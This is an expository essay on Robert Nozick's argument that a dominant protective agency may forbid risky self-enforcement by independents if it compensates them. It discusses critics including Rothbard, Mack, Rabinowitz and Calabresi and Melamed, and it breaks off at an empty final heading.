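# Nozick's independents and the principle of compensation: may a dominant protector override those who refuse it?

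## What are protective agencies, and who are the independents?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a state may protect people against force, theft and fraud, enforce their contracts, and do very little else. He called this the minimal state. The book is most famous for Nozick's disagreement with John Rawls over economic justice, but its first part concerns the prior question of whether any state could exist without wronging the people under it.

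Suppose a territory has no government, and the people there pay private firms, called protective agencies, to protect them. Over the years nearly everyone comes to hire the same agency, but a few people, the independents, hire none and look after their own rights. One independent decides for himself that a neighbour has robbed him, and sets off to take back what he lost and punish the neighbour. The neighbour is a client of the agency, which does not trust the independent's judgement and wants to forbid him to act on it. Nozick thought that the agency may do this, so long as it compensates independents for the disadvantage that the ban causes them. If it could not rightly do this, it could not rightly become a state either.

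### Rights without a government

Nozick started from the state of nature that the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke described, in which people have moral rights but no government. They may do as they like with themselves and their possessions, as long as they obey a moral law against harming another person's life, health, liberty or property.

Locke held that everyone has the right to enforce the law of nature against those who break it. Anyone may defend himself or others against an attacker. The victim, or an agent acting for him, may take enough from the offender to repair the harm. Anyone may also punish the offender, but only in proportion to the offence and only as far as reparation and restraint require. A firm that sells protection therefore needs no special authority, because it does for its clients what they already had a right to do.

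Someone who punishes too harshly violates the rights of the person he punishes, who may then seek redress. Locke thought this would happen constantly, because people who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overestimate the harm they have suffered, and punish in anger. The other side feels wronged and retaliates, and there is no sure way to end the feud because neither side can know that the other has stopped. A weak victim may get no redress. Locke concluded that people need a government, but Nozick wanted to see first how far they could solve these problems through voluntary agreements.

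Nozick admitted in his preface that he had no precise theory of why people have these rights, but he did argue for their form. He held that a right is a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person that holds even when breaking it would do more good overall. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime will rampage through part of a town, killing and burning. Someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. He ought to do so if the aim is to minimize the total number of rights violations, but he may not if rights are side constraints.

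Why accept such a constraint, if violations are so bad? Nozick answers that people are separate. A person who goes to the dentist bears pain now for his own later benefit, but when a community sacrifices one member for the rest, he bears the cost and other people get the benefit. No larger being called "society" comes out ahead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack finds this argument suggestive but incomplete. A utilitarian can hold that it is rational to avoid the greater cost, whoever bears it, without believing in any larger being. And even if nobody has to sacrifice himself for others, Nozick needs a further argument to show that those who impose the sacrifice wrong him.

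If the constraint holds, the firm loses its easiest defence, which is that forbidding the man to punish his neighbour would mean fewer injustices in the territory. Nozick also thought a state could not forbid people things for their own good, but he conceded that the argument from separate lives does not fully establish this, because it only rules out sacrificing one person to benefit another. He declined to say whether side constraints still apply when the alternative is a catastrophe.

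### The anarchist's charge

Nozick traced his interest in individualist anarchism to a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard, its leading advocate. Individualist anarchists accept Lockean rights, private property and free markets, and conclude that no state is legitimate, however small.

Their main charge is that the state's monopoly on force is wrong in itself, even when honest and competent officials run it. State officials punish people who violate rights, so they must believe that such punishment is sometimes permissible, yet they forbid private people to inflict it. A private person who punishes a guilty man in due measure violates nobody's rights, so the state violates the punisher's rights if it punishes him for doing so. The second charge is that a state wrongs people when it threatens them until they pay for a stranger's protection, because declining to pay does the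 stranger no wrong.

Nozick took this seriously because he shared nearly all the premises. He replied with a history in which a state grows out of private protection and nobody's rights are violated along the way. He took a state to do two things that a private firm apparently does not. It announces that it will punish, as far as it can, everyone it finds using force without its permission, and it protects everyone in its territory. He placed the ultraminimal state between the firm and the minimal state. It controls all use of force in its territory except immediate self-defence, but protects only those who pay.

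Nozick therefore had to justify two transitions. The first is from a system of private firms to an ultraminimal state. He wanted to show that this would happen without anyone planning it and without violating anyone's rights. The second is from the ultraminimal state to a minimal state. He claimed that this step is morally required, because those who run the monopoly may not keep it while leaving other people in the territory without protection.

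The complaint about money is less serious than it looks. In an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Mack points out that the agency Nozick ends up defending sells its services and taxes nobody. It has customers and a board of directors rather than citizens and a legislature. Nozick did introduce the minimal state by comparing it to an ultraminimal state plus tax-funded protection vouchers, which sounds like what Rothbard objected to, but Mack regards this language as ill-chosen. The objection to the agency's monopoly remains.

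### How one agency comes to dominate

The first protective associations in Nozick's story are groups of people who promise to come whenever a member calls. This works badly because everyone is always on duty, and a paranoid or quarrelsome member can summon the others just by saying that someone has wronged him. So some people begin to protect others for a living, selling different policies at different prices. These firms need a procedure for finding out who is in the right, since two of their own clients may accuse each other and joining every client's quarrel would ruin them. They also want to stop clients from taking private revenge, and can do so by refusing to protect them from counter-retaliation for any revenge the firm did not approve.

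At first several firms compete in the same area, and eventually a client of one accuses a client of another. If the firms reach different verdicts, one will try to punish someone the other is defending. Nozick thought only three outcomes were worth considering. One firm may always win these fights, so the loser's clients, now poorly protected, switch to the winner. Each firm may instead win close to its own base, so people on the wrong side move or change firms until something like a border forms. Or the firms may be evenly matched and, to avoid an endless and expensive war, agree to send disputed cases to a common judge and abide by the ruling.

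Nozick claimed that in every case almost everyone in a given area ends up under one system for judging and enforcing claims, run by a dominant protective agency that may be a single firm or a federation of firms. He knew this would surprise economists who think lasting monopolies usually need government help, and he answered that protection is an unusual good because its value depends on how strong everyone else's protector is. Someone with the second-best car can still drive to work, but someone with the second-best protector loses in a conflict with a client of the best one. Each customer who moves to the strongest firm makes the weaker firms' policies worth less, which gives their remaining customers a reason to move as well.

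Mack describes how clients could be drawn to a larger agency without anyone losing a fight. Two clients of the same firm, or of firms in the same network, can settle a dispute peacefully and at low cost, so each new client makes the network more attractive to the next. This resembles the spread of money, a comparison Nozick made himself. Traders who barter learn to accept whatever good others most readily accept, and end up with a currency that nobody proposed. Nozick called this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, he later repeated that the dominant protective agency would arise by legitimate steps, without anyone needing to intend a state.

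### Is it really one agency?

Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, attacked this story at almost every step. He objected that firms that fight each other cannot all be acting in good faith, as Nozick had assumed they were, because at least one side in any battle is the aggressor. That seems too hasty, because two firms can investigate honestly and disagree about who stole a horse, and the one that is wrong will then use force against an innocent man by mistake. Rothbard's argument about cost is stronger. War is expensive and drives customers away, so sensible firms would agree on arbitrators in advance, and we should expect the outcome with common judges.

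This is also the outcome in which a dominant agency is hardest to find. Nozick said that agreements of this kind produce "one unified federal judicial system". Rothbard disagreed, because a dispute between two firms needs only one outsider to settle it, and different pairs of firms could choose different outsiders. He noted that the United States had over 23,000 professional arbitrators and saw no need for a supreme court above them. He also repeated a comparison from Childs's *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977), that one might as well group all food growers together and say that they hold a monopoly of food. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack, who credits the objection to Childs and to a 1978 paper of his own, states it more cautiously. The federated firms may still compete on price and on the kind of protection they sell, and this competition may be too great for the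 federation to count as a state.

The objection is a good reason not to call such a federation a monopoly, but Nozick's treatment of the independents can still hold. The dominant agency can be several firms, provided that nearly everyone accepts some common procedure and the firms are willing to act together against an outsider who does not. It is less certain that they would act together, since a member firm that found an independent's methods sound might make its own agreement with him.

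Rothbard also appealed to history. At the fairs of Champagne, for centuries the main international market in Europe, merchants, nobles and the Church all ran courts that competed for business, and no single court took over. For a thousand years, until Cromwell's conquest, he wrote, Ireland had many schools of jurists and protection agencies, and none became dominant. Lawyers, arbitrators and private guards show no drift toward monopoly today.

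The modern examples are weak evidence. Nozick had already observed that people can take their disputes to private judges, and that they turn to the state because they need someone who can enforce a ruling against the loser's will. Arbitrators and guards in the United States work in a country where the state already provides that enforcement. The Champagne courts show competition among judges more clearly than competition among enforcers. Ireland is the difficult case for Nozick. If Rothbard described it correctly, a dominant agency is at most one possible result of free competition in protection, and Nozick needed it to be the expected result.

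Another historical objection is that no actual state began in Nozick's way. Rothbard held that every state whose origins are on record began in conquest and violence, so Nozick ought to join the anarchists, call for the abolition of existing states, and wait for the invisible hand to operate. Nozick had partly anticipated this objection, saying that we learn much by seeing how a state could have arisen, even if none arose that way. This reply works against the claim that any state must violate rights, since one possible history without a violation refutes it. It does much less to justify existing governments, because a state that began in violence does not become legitimate just because it could have begun peacefully.

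Mises Wire's *Nozick and the Minimal State* raises a neater objection. If customers are drawn to the strongest firm, they have no reason to stop joining before everyone has joined, yet Nozick needs some people to stay outside, or there is nobody to forbid and nobody to compensate. If customers are not drawn to it, no firm becomes dominant. But a larger agency attracts people who want to buy protection, and some people may not want to buy it from anyone, on principle or out of distrust. The article supposes that Nozick needs many such people, but he does not, and he said that there might be only one. If there were none, the agency would have everyone's agreement, and the anarchist could not name anyone it had wronged.

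### The independents

Nozick called people who do not join the dominant protective agency "independents". They live among the agency's clients, buy protection from nobody, and enforce their own rights against everyone. Nozick suggested that such a situation might have arisen in North America if settlers had not forced the native peoples off their land and some of those peoples had refused to join the settlers' society. Locke held that no one may force another person into civil society, and that people may keep the liberty of the state of nature even when most of their neighbours give it up.

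The agency might try to keep independents at a distance. Its clients could refuse to let anyone onto their land who had not first given up the right to retaliate and punish. The agency's territory would then look like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes where the independents live. Nozick saw that this would not be enough, because an independent might have a device that can strike across the boundary, or a helicopter that takes him straight to the person he wants to punish without touching anyone else's land.

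Two of his footnotes raise further problems for the plan. One concerns a person whose enemies buy up all the land around him, so that he cannot leave home without trespassing. Nozick thought that a libertarian theory has to rule this out, and he relied on a limit on property rights that he develops later in the book. In the other, he holds that if an offender refuses to pay what he owes or to make himself available for punishment, and there is no other remedy, the victim may go onto his land and collect. So an independent whose complaint is genuine may cross the fence, and the agency often does not know whether the complaint is genuine.

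Or the agency could let the independent act on the facts as he sees them, check afterwards whether he had punished the wrong person or gone too far, and punish him if and only if he had. This would fully respect his rights, but in the meantime the client may be badly hurt or killed, and an inquiry that clears the client will then be of no use to him. Nozick thought it clear that, at some probability of error short of certainty, the agency may stop the independent until it has found out whether its client really wronged him.

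Nozick imagined agencies announcing that they will punish anyone who punishes a client without first establishing the client's guilt by some specified procedure, *even if the client turns out to be guilty*. Customers would presumably want a firm that did this. It seems a person could make such an announcement on his own behalf, and he could appoint an agency to make it and carry it out for him.

The independent has a good answer. He tells the agency to get out of his way because its client robbed him, he has the right to punish robbers, and he is violating no one's rights. If the agency does not know that its client is guilty, he says, that is not his fault. If he is right about the facts, it is hard to say what entitles the agency to stop him, and harder to say what entitles it to punish him afterwards. He might even claim the right to defend himself against the agency. Nozick thought we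 could not settle this without first working out whether people may forbid an act that only risks violating a right, and whether a guilty man has a right to a reliable procedure before anyone punishes him.

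## When may a person's rights be crossed without consent if compensation is paid?

Before asking about acts that might violate someone's rights, Nozick considered the simpler case of acts that certainly intrude on what those rights protect, which he called boundary crossings. Suppose a man takes your bicycle without asking and leaves enough money to make up for it. Is the payment enough, or may you also forbid him to do it? Nozick took a system to forbid an act if it penalizes the person who does it, in addition to making him compensate the victim. So a rule that only makes people pay for what they take does not forbid taking.

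Nozick asks why any act should be forbidden if the person who does it compensates his victims, and why we should not forbid every crossing of a person's rights to which that person did not consent beforehand. Both extremes are hard to accept. If compensation were always enough, anyone with money could take your things or break your arm whenever he liked. If prior consent were always necessary, a careful driver who skidded on ice would deserve punishment.

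Nozick held that people may permit others to do anything to them, unless they owe it to a third party not to. Locke, by contrast, had thought that people cannot permit others to kill them, because they have no right to kill themselves.

### Full compensation

Full compensation leaves a person no worse off than he would have been if the other had not acted. Nozick admitted that he was ignoring some difficulties with this comparison. If a man's business was already failing, for example, it isn't clear whether we should compare his position with where he was or with where he was heading. Nozick did tentatively hold that compensation should cover only what a reasonably prudent person would have lost. If someone floods your cellar and you leave your books in the water when you could easily have carried them upstairs, he doesn't owe you for the books.

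Even a system that allows every crossing for a price has to forbid one thing, which is crossing a boundary and then refusing to pay. It may also need to punish people who try to avoid paying by hiding. Nozick worked this out as a gamble. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch the offender, and G what he gains if they don't. If they do catch him, he must pay compensation C, bear the distress D of arrest and trial, and cover the expense E of finding and trying him. The crossing is a good bet for him whenever

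p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

Suppose a thief stands to gain 1,000 dollars, the three costs come to 2,000, and the chance of capture is one in five. His expected cost is 400 and his expected gain is 800, so compensation alone will not deter him. Adding a punishment of 1,000, equal to his gain, raises the expected cost only to 600. Nozick noticed that this is awkward for anyone who thinks punishment should never exceed what the offender deserves, since the punishment a thief deserves may be too small to deter theft.

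This is a reason to punish people who hide, but not the man who takes the bicycle openly and leaves his address with the money.

### Who gets the gain

Suppose a film company wants to use a farmer's meadow for a day. The farmer would accept as little as 400 dollars and the company would pay as much as 1,000, so a deal would create a gain of 600 dollars. If they bargain, they will settle on a price in between and both will be better off. If the company may use the meadow without asking, provided it pays full compensation, it will pay only 400 dollars. The farmer will be no worse off, but the company will keep the whole gain.

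Nozick objects that allowing people to cross others' rights whenever they pay full compensation sets every price at the level most favorable to the buyer. He has no theory of a just price and doubts that anyone else does, but he thinks nobody has ever given a reason why the buyer should always get all the gains from the exchange.

The company could try to answer this by paying what Nozick called market compensation, the price that the two would have agreed on beforehand, which is usually higher than full compensation. But nobody knows what that price would have been. If the company leaves 700, the farmer will say that he would have held out for 950, and the company will say that it was about to look for another meadow. Nozick thought that the best way to find the price is to let the two bargain, and that any other method would be inaccurate and very cumbersome.

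Full compensation is also hard to calculate when several people want the same thing. A farmer may no longer think 400 leaves him as well off as before if he knows that a second company would have paid him 900. And if anyone may take a thing by paying its owner, the first person to seize it becomes its owner until someone else takes it and pays him. Nozick asked why such a middleman should receive anything.

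Nozick thought the gain needs dividing both when someone uses another person's property to make something and when he damages it as a side effect, as when smoke drifts over a field. His reason was that a place to put your smoke is also something people can sell.

### Why the neighbours matter

The argument about dividing gains applies equally to crossing someone's meadow and breaking someone's arm, but most of us think there is something worse about breaking an arm, which Nozick explained by the fear it causes.

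In Nozick's example, a man learns that an acquaintance slipped in front of someone's house, broke his arm, sued, and collected 2,000 dollars. The man may well think that the money was worth the broken arm. Then a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month, and I will pay you 2,000 dollars if I do." The man will spend the month afraid rather than feeling lucky, even though the injury and the payment are the same as in the acquaintance's case.

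The stranger could offer to pay for the fear as well. Nozick thought this would not work, because where everyone may commit assault if they compensate the victim, people fear assault in general. The victim was already afraid before he heard of this particular stranger, so it is hard to see why the stranger should pay for all of that fear. Other people were also afraid but were not attacked, so they have no attacker to compensate them. Because their fear goes uncompensated, Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding assault, even if every victim receives full compensation.

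Nozick contrasted this with a warning that someone may take your car next month and will compensate you fully for the car and the inconvenience. You would not spend that month in dread. He used the difference to separate private wrongs, where compensating the victim is enough, from wrongs with a public side because people fear them even when they know they will be compensated.

Nozick then looked for ways around his own argument. If attackers paid their victims at once and bribed them to keep quiet, nobody else would hear about the attacks, but people would still know that the system allowed attacks, and they could not estimate the danger. Or a very rich man might announce that he will assault people at will and compensate everyone the announcement frightens. Nozick replied that people would worry about announcements they had missed. He conceded that this fear might be too faint to justify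 stopping the man, and added that the man might owe market compensation, which would be hard to calculate without negotiating.

It is odd that people would be afraid even when they know the payment will cover everything. They would be nervous even if the stranger offered 500 dollars more than full compensation, and even if a machine broke the arm, so that he could not go too far. Nozick's answer was that people fear parts of a package regardless of whether the whole is worth having. He also wondered whether people who grew up among random assaults would get used to them, and admitted that if they did, the fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we forbid such acts.

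Nozick held that fear can justify forbidding an act only if the act crosses someone's boundary. A neighbour's sinister-looking house therefore cannot be forbidden, however many people it frightens. When an act does cross a boundary, fear can be a reason to forbid it instead of allowing it with compensation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Mack asks whether there is any right against fear, but Nozick's argument does not rely on one.

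Rabinowitz (1978) makes a more serious criticism in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick. Nozick usually asks what one person may do to another in a state of nature, judging each act by itself. In the argument from fear, he compares whole systems of rules and picks the one with the better results. Nozick considered whether the argument was too utilitarian, and replied that we must look at the effects of not forbidding an act as well as the effects of the act. Rabinowitz thinks that the conflict remains. The man who wants to break one arm did not cause the general fear, yet Nozick forbids him because of what would happen if everyone could break arms. Nobody in a state of nature chooses between systems, and if people there may forbid an act for this sort of reason, Nozick has made a large exception to his own method. Nozick saw that the point might have far-reaching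 implications, but left them for later investigation.

### When nobody can ask

These arguments, together with some smaller ones, support requiring consent for every crossing. Some injuries are beyond compensation. Someone who crosses a boundary may be unable to pay the compensation he owes. And people are worse off knowing that others may upset their plans at any time. Why, then, did Nozick allow any crossings without consent?

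One reason was that if we punished people for accidental crossings, nobody could be sure of staying out of trouble, however careful they were, and many people would think it unfair.

But Nozick was more interested in people who know that they will, or well might, cross a boundary and cannot get permission. You may know whom you will affect but have no way to reach him in time. You may know that you will affect somebody but be unable to find out who without an expensive survey of everyone it could be. Or the person may be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Nozick thought it arbitrary to treat cases where getting permission is impossible quite differently from those where it is extremely expensive, because the reason for allowing the crossing can be the same in both, namely that the act does a great deal of good and its benefits can cover compensation for the harm.

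Suppose the farmer is the man in the monastery, and it would cost the film company 700 dollars to get him out and negotiate. The deal is worth only 600 to the two of them together, so if the company must ask first, it will not make the film. If it may film now and pay later, and working out the payment costs 50, they still have 550 to share, and the farmer can come home to more than his 400.

Nozick's permission applies only if something prevents the company from obtaining consent, and this must be "some factor other than the victim's refusing to agree". If the farmer is at home and says no, the company may not count his refusal as what prevented consent, however much it would gain or pay him.

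Even where asking first is costly, Nozick did not allow every crossing that would save money. An economist might recommend crossing first whenever bargaining beforehand costs more than compensating afterwards. By that rule, if it cost a company 60 dollars to reach a farmer and 50 to compensate him later, the company could use his meadow without permission to save ten dollars. Nozick thought such a slight benefit could not justify the crossing, even if the farmer received more than full compensation. He noticed that requiring the benefits to be "great enough" helps very little unless somebody has the job of deciding what is great enough. He concluded that an answer must take account of fear, the division of gains and the cost of bargaining, but that he had not found a precise principle. This matters because the rest of his argument for the state depends on saying when one person may override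 another and pay compensation.

### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers their standard vocabulary for this choice. A property rule protects something of yours if anyone who wants it must buy it from you at a price you accept. A liability rule protects it if others may take or destroy it without your agreement, as long as they pay a price set by somebody else, such as a court, even if you would have asked for more. The same house can have both kinds of protection, because a private buyer needs the owner's agreement, while the government may compel the owner to sell.

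Calabresi and Melamed explain why we treat a driver differently from a thief. A driver cannot negotiate with everyone he might run over, so the law makes him pay for the harm afterwards. A thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he can make the owner an offer. If he only had to pay the court's valuation, he could turn the owner's property rule into a liability rule whenever he wanted, and that valuation might be well below what the owner would have accepted. This is why they would punish a thief even if he were always caught and always paid.

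Calabresi and Melamed's view is so far close to Nozick's, but they disagree with him about people who hold out. They imagine a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay 100 dollars for a park, or 10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plots at 8,000 dollars, or 8 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner has a reason to exaggerate what his plot is worth to him, to get a bigger share of the extra 2 million, and if enough of them do this there will be no park. Calabresi and Melamed see this as a good reason for a liability rule, under which the town takes the land at a price it sets.

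Calabresi and Melamed treat a hold-out as an obstacle to an efficient bargain, but on the plain reading of Nozick's condition he is a person who has refused, and the town must do without his plot. Calabresi and Melamed's own discussion gives Nozick some support. When an owner says that his land is worth 12,000 dollars to him, he may be bluffing or he may love the place. Nobody else can be sure which, so a rule that lets the town override bluffers will also let it override people who mean what they say.

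### The man who owns the rope

Rabinowitz devised a case to test whether Nozick is entitled to this condition. John is on a beach and sees his daughter drowning. The safest way to save her is to throw her a rope, and Sam, a fisherman, has one in his boat. Sam offers to let John use it for 4,000 dollars. John answers that he will take the rope whether or not Sam agrees, and pay him full compensation for its use.

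Rabinowitz assumes that a libertarian like Nozick must side with Sam. He goes through Nozick's reasons for requiring consent and finds that none of them helps Sam much. John can easily pay for the use of a rope. It may be slightly unfair if the whole gain goes to John, but it is also unfair to make him pay a high price to a man who is exploiting his misfortune. People would not live in fear if they knew that others might borrow their ropes to save a life. Nozick himself said he would not be afraid if someone might take his car and pay for it. People would probably feel safer, since any of them might need a rope one day.

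Nozick's condition does settle the case, because Sam is present and has refused. But nothing in the arguments about fear, gains or bargaining costs explains why his refusal should count for so much. Rabinowitz thinks Nozick needed a simpler principle, which follows more directly from the idea that no person is a resource for others. The principle is that nobody may force another person to serve him productively. You serve someone productively if dealing with you leaves him better off than he would have been if you had never existed or had nothing to do with him. Sam may keep his rope, because his refusal leaves John no worse off than if Sam had never been on the beach. The same principle forbids the stranger to break an arm and pay for it, so Nozick would not need the argument from fear.

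Many readers will think that John should take the rope, and will object to the principle because it forbids this. They can keep Nozick's three considerations and drop the condition about refusal, at least in emergencies. But if Nozick did the same, it would be less clear why he objects to ordinary governments. If a good enough reason and a fair payment can override Sam's refusal, an agency with a good enough reason can override people's refusals too.

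### Does Nozick weaken the rights he began with?

Mack's criticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Nozick, when he discusses compensation, seems to assume that a right by itself is protected only by a liability rule, so others may cross it if they pay. On this reading, the protection becomes as strong as a property rule, which requires the holder's consent, only when something makes proper payment impossible or very difficult, such as widespread fear or the need to bargain to find the right price. Because these conditions are common, the two kinds of protection usually have the same effect.

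But they are not the same, and Mack points out that Nozick drops the weaker kind later in the book. In his chapter on distributive justice, Nozick holds that the core of a property right in something is the right to decide what happens to it. He objects there to taking the fruits of a person's labour without consent, and never suggests that enough compensation would make this acceptable. He had also written earlier that nobody may use people for the ends of others without their consent.

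Mack explains how this could happen. Nozick defended side constraints by arguing that nobody may impose a sacrifice on one person for the sake of others. If you receive full compensation, you have not borne a loss, so that argument does not show that anyone has wronged you. It supports protecting your welfare, but Nozick needs a further argument to protect your choices.

Mack also draws a consequence that is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nozick's book. If only a liability rule protects people's right to their money, the dominant agency could tax everyone, as long as each person received protection worth at least what the agency took from him. The agency could argue that separate bargains with everyone are not feasible, because many people would refuse to pay and still enjoy the safety their neighbours had paid for. In his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Mack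 recalls asking Nozick, probably around 1980, whether he had foreseen an argument like this, and Nozick said he had not.

A defender of Nozick can point out that he objected to a system that allows crossings for compensation partly because it "embodies the use of persons as means". So he did not think that payment makes up for everything. The defender can read the permission to cross as an exception for people whom nobody can ask. The company uses the farmer's meadow while he is away in a monastery, and it tries to leave him as well off as if they had been able to talk. It has not overruled him, because he never had the chance to refuse. The condition about refusal also blocks the argument for taxation, since people who hope to benefit without paying have declined to buy, whatever their motives.

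The defender's reading is probably the best way to make Nozick consistent, though the order of his argument suits Mack better. Nozick starts by asking why we should forbid any act if its victims are compensated, and he mentions the use of persons as means only briefly, among several further considerations. The two readings differ if someone knows exactly what price you would have accepted, can take what he wants without frightening anybody, and always leaves you a fair share of the gain. Nozick would have very little objection to this person on Mack's reading, but on the defender's reading the person would still need your consent.

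The agency knows who the independents are and could ask for their consent, and they have declined to join. An exception for people who cannot be asked therefore does not cover them. If the agency may still stop them, the reason must be the danger they pose to its clients.

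## When may a risky activity be forbidden, and what is owed to the person forbidden?

Before an independent acts, the agency can object only that he may be mistaken, so it needs a reason why people may forbid an act that might do no harm. Nozick looked for one in more ordinary dangers, such as cars and factories.

### Risks too small to fear

Suppose a thousand lorries use the road outside your house, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of killing you this year. No single lorry is worth worrying about, but together they give you about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, which might well frighten you. Nozick's argument from fear would let people forbid the thousand lorries as a group, but it doesn't settle which lorries to stop. No one driver caused your fear, and taking one lorry off the road would not calm you. Yet banning them all would be needlessly strict, because some could run without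 frightening anyone.

Somebody would have to choose which risks to allow. A government could tax each lorry, or decide which journeys were valuable enough to permit. Most of us accept this kind of judgement. We let trains run past people's houses, but we would not let a man play Russian roulette on passers-by, even if his revolver had so many empty chambers that it was no more dangerous than the trains. In a state of nature, nobody is entitled to make this judgement for everyone else. Nozick thought some invisible-hand process might keep the total risk down, but he admitted nobody had described one.

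A theory of rights might try to settle the matter by saying how much risk violates a person's rights. Presumably it would tolerate only a smaller chance of a worse injury. If p is the chance of harm and H is its size, an act would violate your rights whenever

p × H ≥ V,

where V is the same fixed amount for every act. Nozick asked how anyone could choose V. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny from you violates your rights, so V can be no more than a penny. But a driver who has one chance in a million of doing 100,000 dollars' worth of damage to your house exposes you to an expected harm of ten cents, so he would violate your rights just by driving past. If we raise V far enough to let him drive, we also let people steal dimes from you. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way out. He suggested in a footnote that a theory might draw the line using some consideration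 other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that did.

### Paying for danger

People in a state of nature must decide how to treat risky acts even if nobody can say which risks violate rights. They could ban a risky act and punish anyone who does it, even if he hurts nobody. They could allow it and make the person who does it compensate anyone he hurts. Or they could make him compensate everyone he endangers, hurt or not, much as employers pay more for dangerous work.

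Nozick thought that paying everyone put at risk would be fairest, but working out each risk and collecting each payment would be enormously expensive. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had proposed a cheaper approach, arguing that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because each wants to be free to do the same. Nozick objected that some people would lose by this trade. A child killed by a car, for example, has borne the risk of other people's driving without ever getting to drive.

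Paying only the victims is easier to manage, but a payment made after a victim's death can't benefit them. Nozick's answer was that you could sell the right to the payment in advance. If your estate would receive a million dollars should someone's risky act kill you, and the chance of this is one in 10,000, you could get up to 100 dollars for that right now. This wouldn't make up for your death, but beforehand you might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory.

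Some people have no insurance and could not pay for the harm they might do. If we forbid them to act, we may end up punishing someone who has hurt nobody. Nearly everything people do adds a little to someone else's risk, so a society that forbade every uninsured act would not be very free. But if we let them act, the people they harm may go uncompensated.

### The epileptic driver

Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, in which case a ban would prevent no accidents. We cannot tell in advance which epileptic drivers will be harmless, but Nozick asked why this man should bear the full burden of our ignorance. In a society that depends on cars, a ban would force him to hire a chauffeur or take taxis. Nozick suggested that the people made safer by the ban may forbid him to drive, but must compensate him for the disadvantage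 this causes.

Suppose a man is forbidden to drive because he might endanger others. Running a car costs 4,000 dollars a year and taxis for the same journeys would cost 7,000, so the ban costs him 3,000 dollars a year. If he would also want 1,500 dollars a year for losing the pleasure of driving, full compensation, which would leave him no worse off than before, is 4,500 dollars. But Nozick held that compensation for a ban on a risky act has to cover only the person's disadvantage compared with the normal situation. Here 3,000 dollars is enough, because it lets him get to work and to the shops as other people do.

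Nozick gave no figures, and he did not say whether the neighbours may deduct the 4,000 dollars that the driver no longer spends on a car. They probably may, because ordinary people pay for their own transport. If the driver travelled much more than most people, the neighbours might owe him even less, since losing the extra travel does not put him below the normal situation.

Nozick also thought this rule would prevent bans that were not worth having. If the driver has a thousand neighbours who would each pay two dollars a year for the extra safety, they can raise only 2,000 dollars, which is too little to compensate him, so they must let him drive. If each would pay four dollars, they can raise 4,000 dollars, which is enough, and the ban goes ahead. But the driver values his loss at 4,500 dollars, so the ban costs him more than it is worth to everyone else. The rule prevents bans whose benefits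 are smaller than the disadvantage, as Nozick said, but it allows some other wasteful bans.

### Who gets nothing

The rule cannot apply to every risky act. If a man wants to play Russian roulette on you, you may stop him without compensating him for his lost enjoyment. People who live near a factory also don't have to compensate its owner for lost profits when they forbid him to use a cheap but very dangerous process.

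Nozick first tried to separate these cases from the driver's by the kind of activity involved. Almost everyone drives, driving matters in people's lives, and the man with epilepsy merely does it more dangerously than others. Hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on strangers. But we can describe the same act in different ways. The man with the revolver could say that he is having fun, which everyone does, and merely does it more dangerously than others. The factory owner could say the same of earning a living.

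So Nozick considered the effect of the ban instead of the kind of activity. The factory owner can still earn a living by safer methods, so the ban makes him poorer without disadvantaging him. The man with the revolver can enjoy himself in other ways. But if the dangerous process were the only way its owner could earn a living, or if Russian roulette with a gun of 100,000 chambers were the only enjoyment a man could have, Nozick thought that perhaps the neighbours should compensate them, though he granted that these were extravagant suppositions.

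Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid someone to do things that only might harm others must compensate him for any disadvantage this causes him. Nozick did not claim to have worked the principle out fully and admitted he was not completely comfortable using it in that state, but for his purposes it was enough that some principle of this kind was correct.

### Disadvantaged compared with whom?

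Nozick also admitted that he had no theory of disadvantage, and Rabinowitz shows how much he needed one. It isn't clear whether the "normal situation" is what is normal in a person's own society or some measure of average well-being there. If it is an average, it could fall when many poor people move in, and a man might then receive less compensation although nothing in his own life had changed. It's also unclear what is owed to someone already below the normal situation. Suppose a poor man with epilepsy is saving for a car because he needs one to get a decent job. If his neighbours forbid him to drive, they could measure his loss from his present position, which hardly changes, or from the normal position he was trying to reach.

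Handfield offers a partial theory of disadvantage in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*. He points out that full compensation depends on how much a particular person values what he lost, while Nozick's "disadvantage" seems to be objective, more like a market price. Someone who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged her is worse off if others forbid it, but Nozick does not count this loss. Similarly, the driver with epilepsy can claim compensation for taxi fares but not for the lost pleasure of driving.

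Handfield tries to explain why an objective measure might be fair. If you owe someone 100,000 dollars, your creditor may make you hand over the money but may not enslave you until you have worked off the debt. One reason is that other banknotes are as good as the ones you lost, while little could replace your freedom of movement. Perhaps, then, people may override a right and pay compensation set by an objective measure if what the right gives you is easy to replace, as taxis replace most of what a car provides.

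This partly supports the 3,000 dollars, but Handfield sees that it begs the question against someone with unusual tastes. A man who lives for driving will say that 3,000 dollars is too little because taxis don't replace what he has lost. Handfield's best reply is that we would not let a debtor keep his banknotes just because he had grown sentimental about them. But the debtor owes that money to someone else, whereas the driver doesn't owe his neighbours the pleasure he takes in driving, so the reply does not show that they may ignore that pleasure.

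### A right to forbid, if you pay

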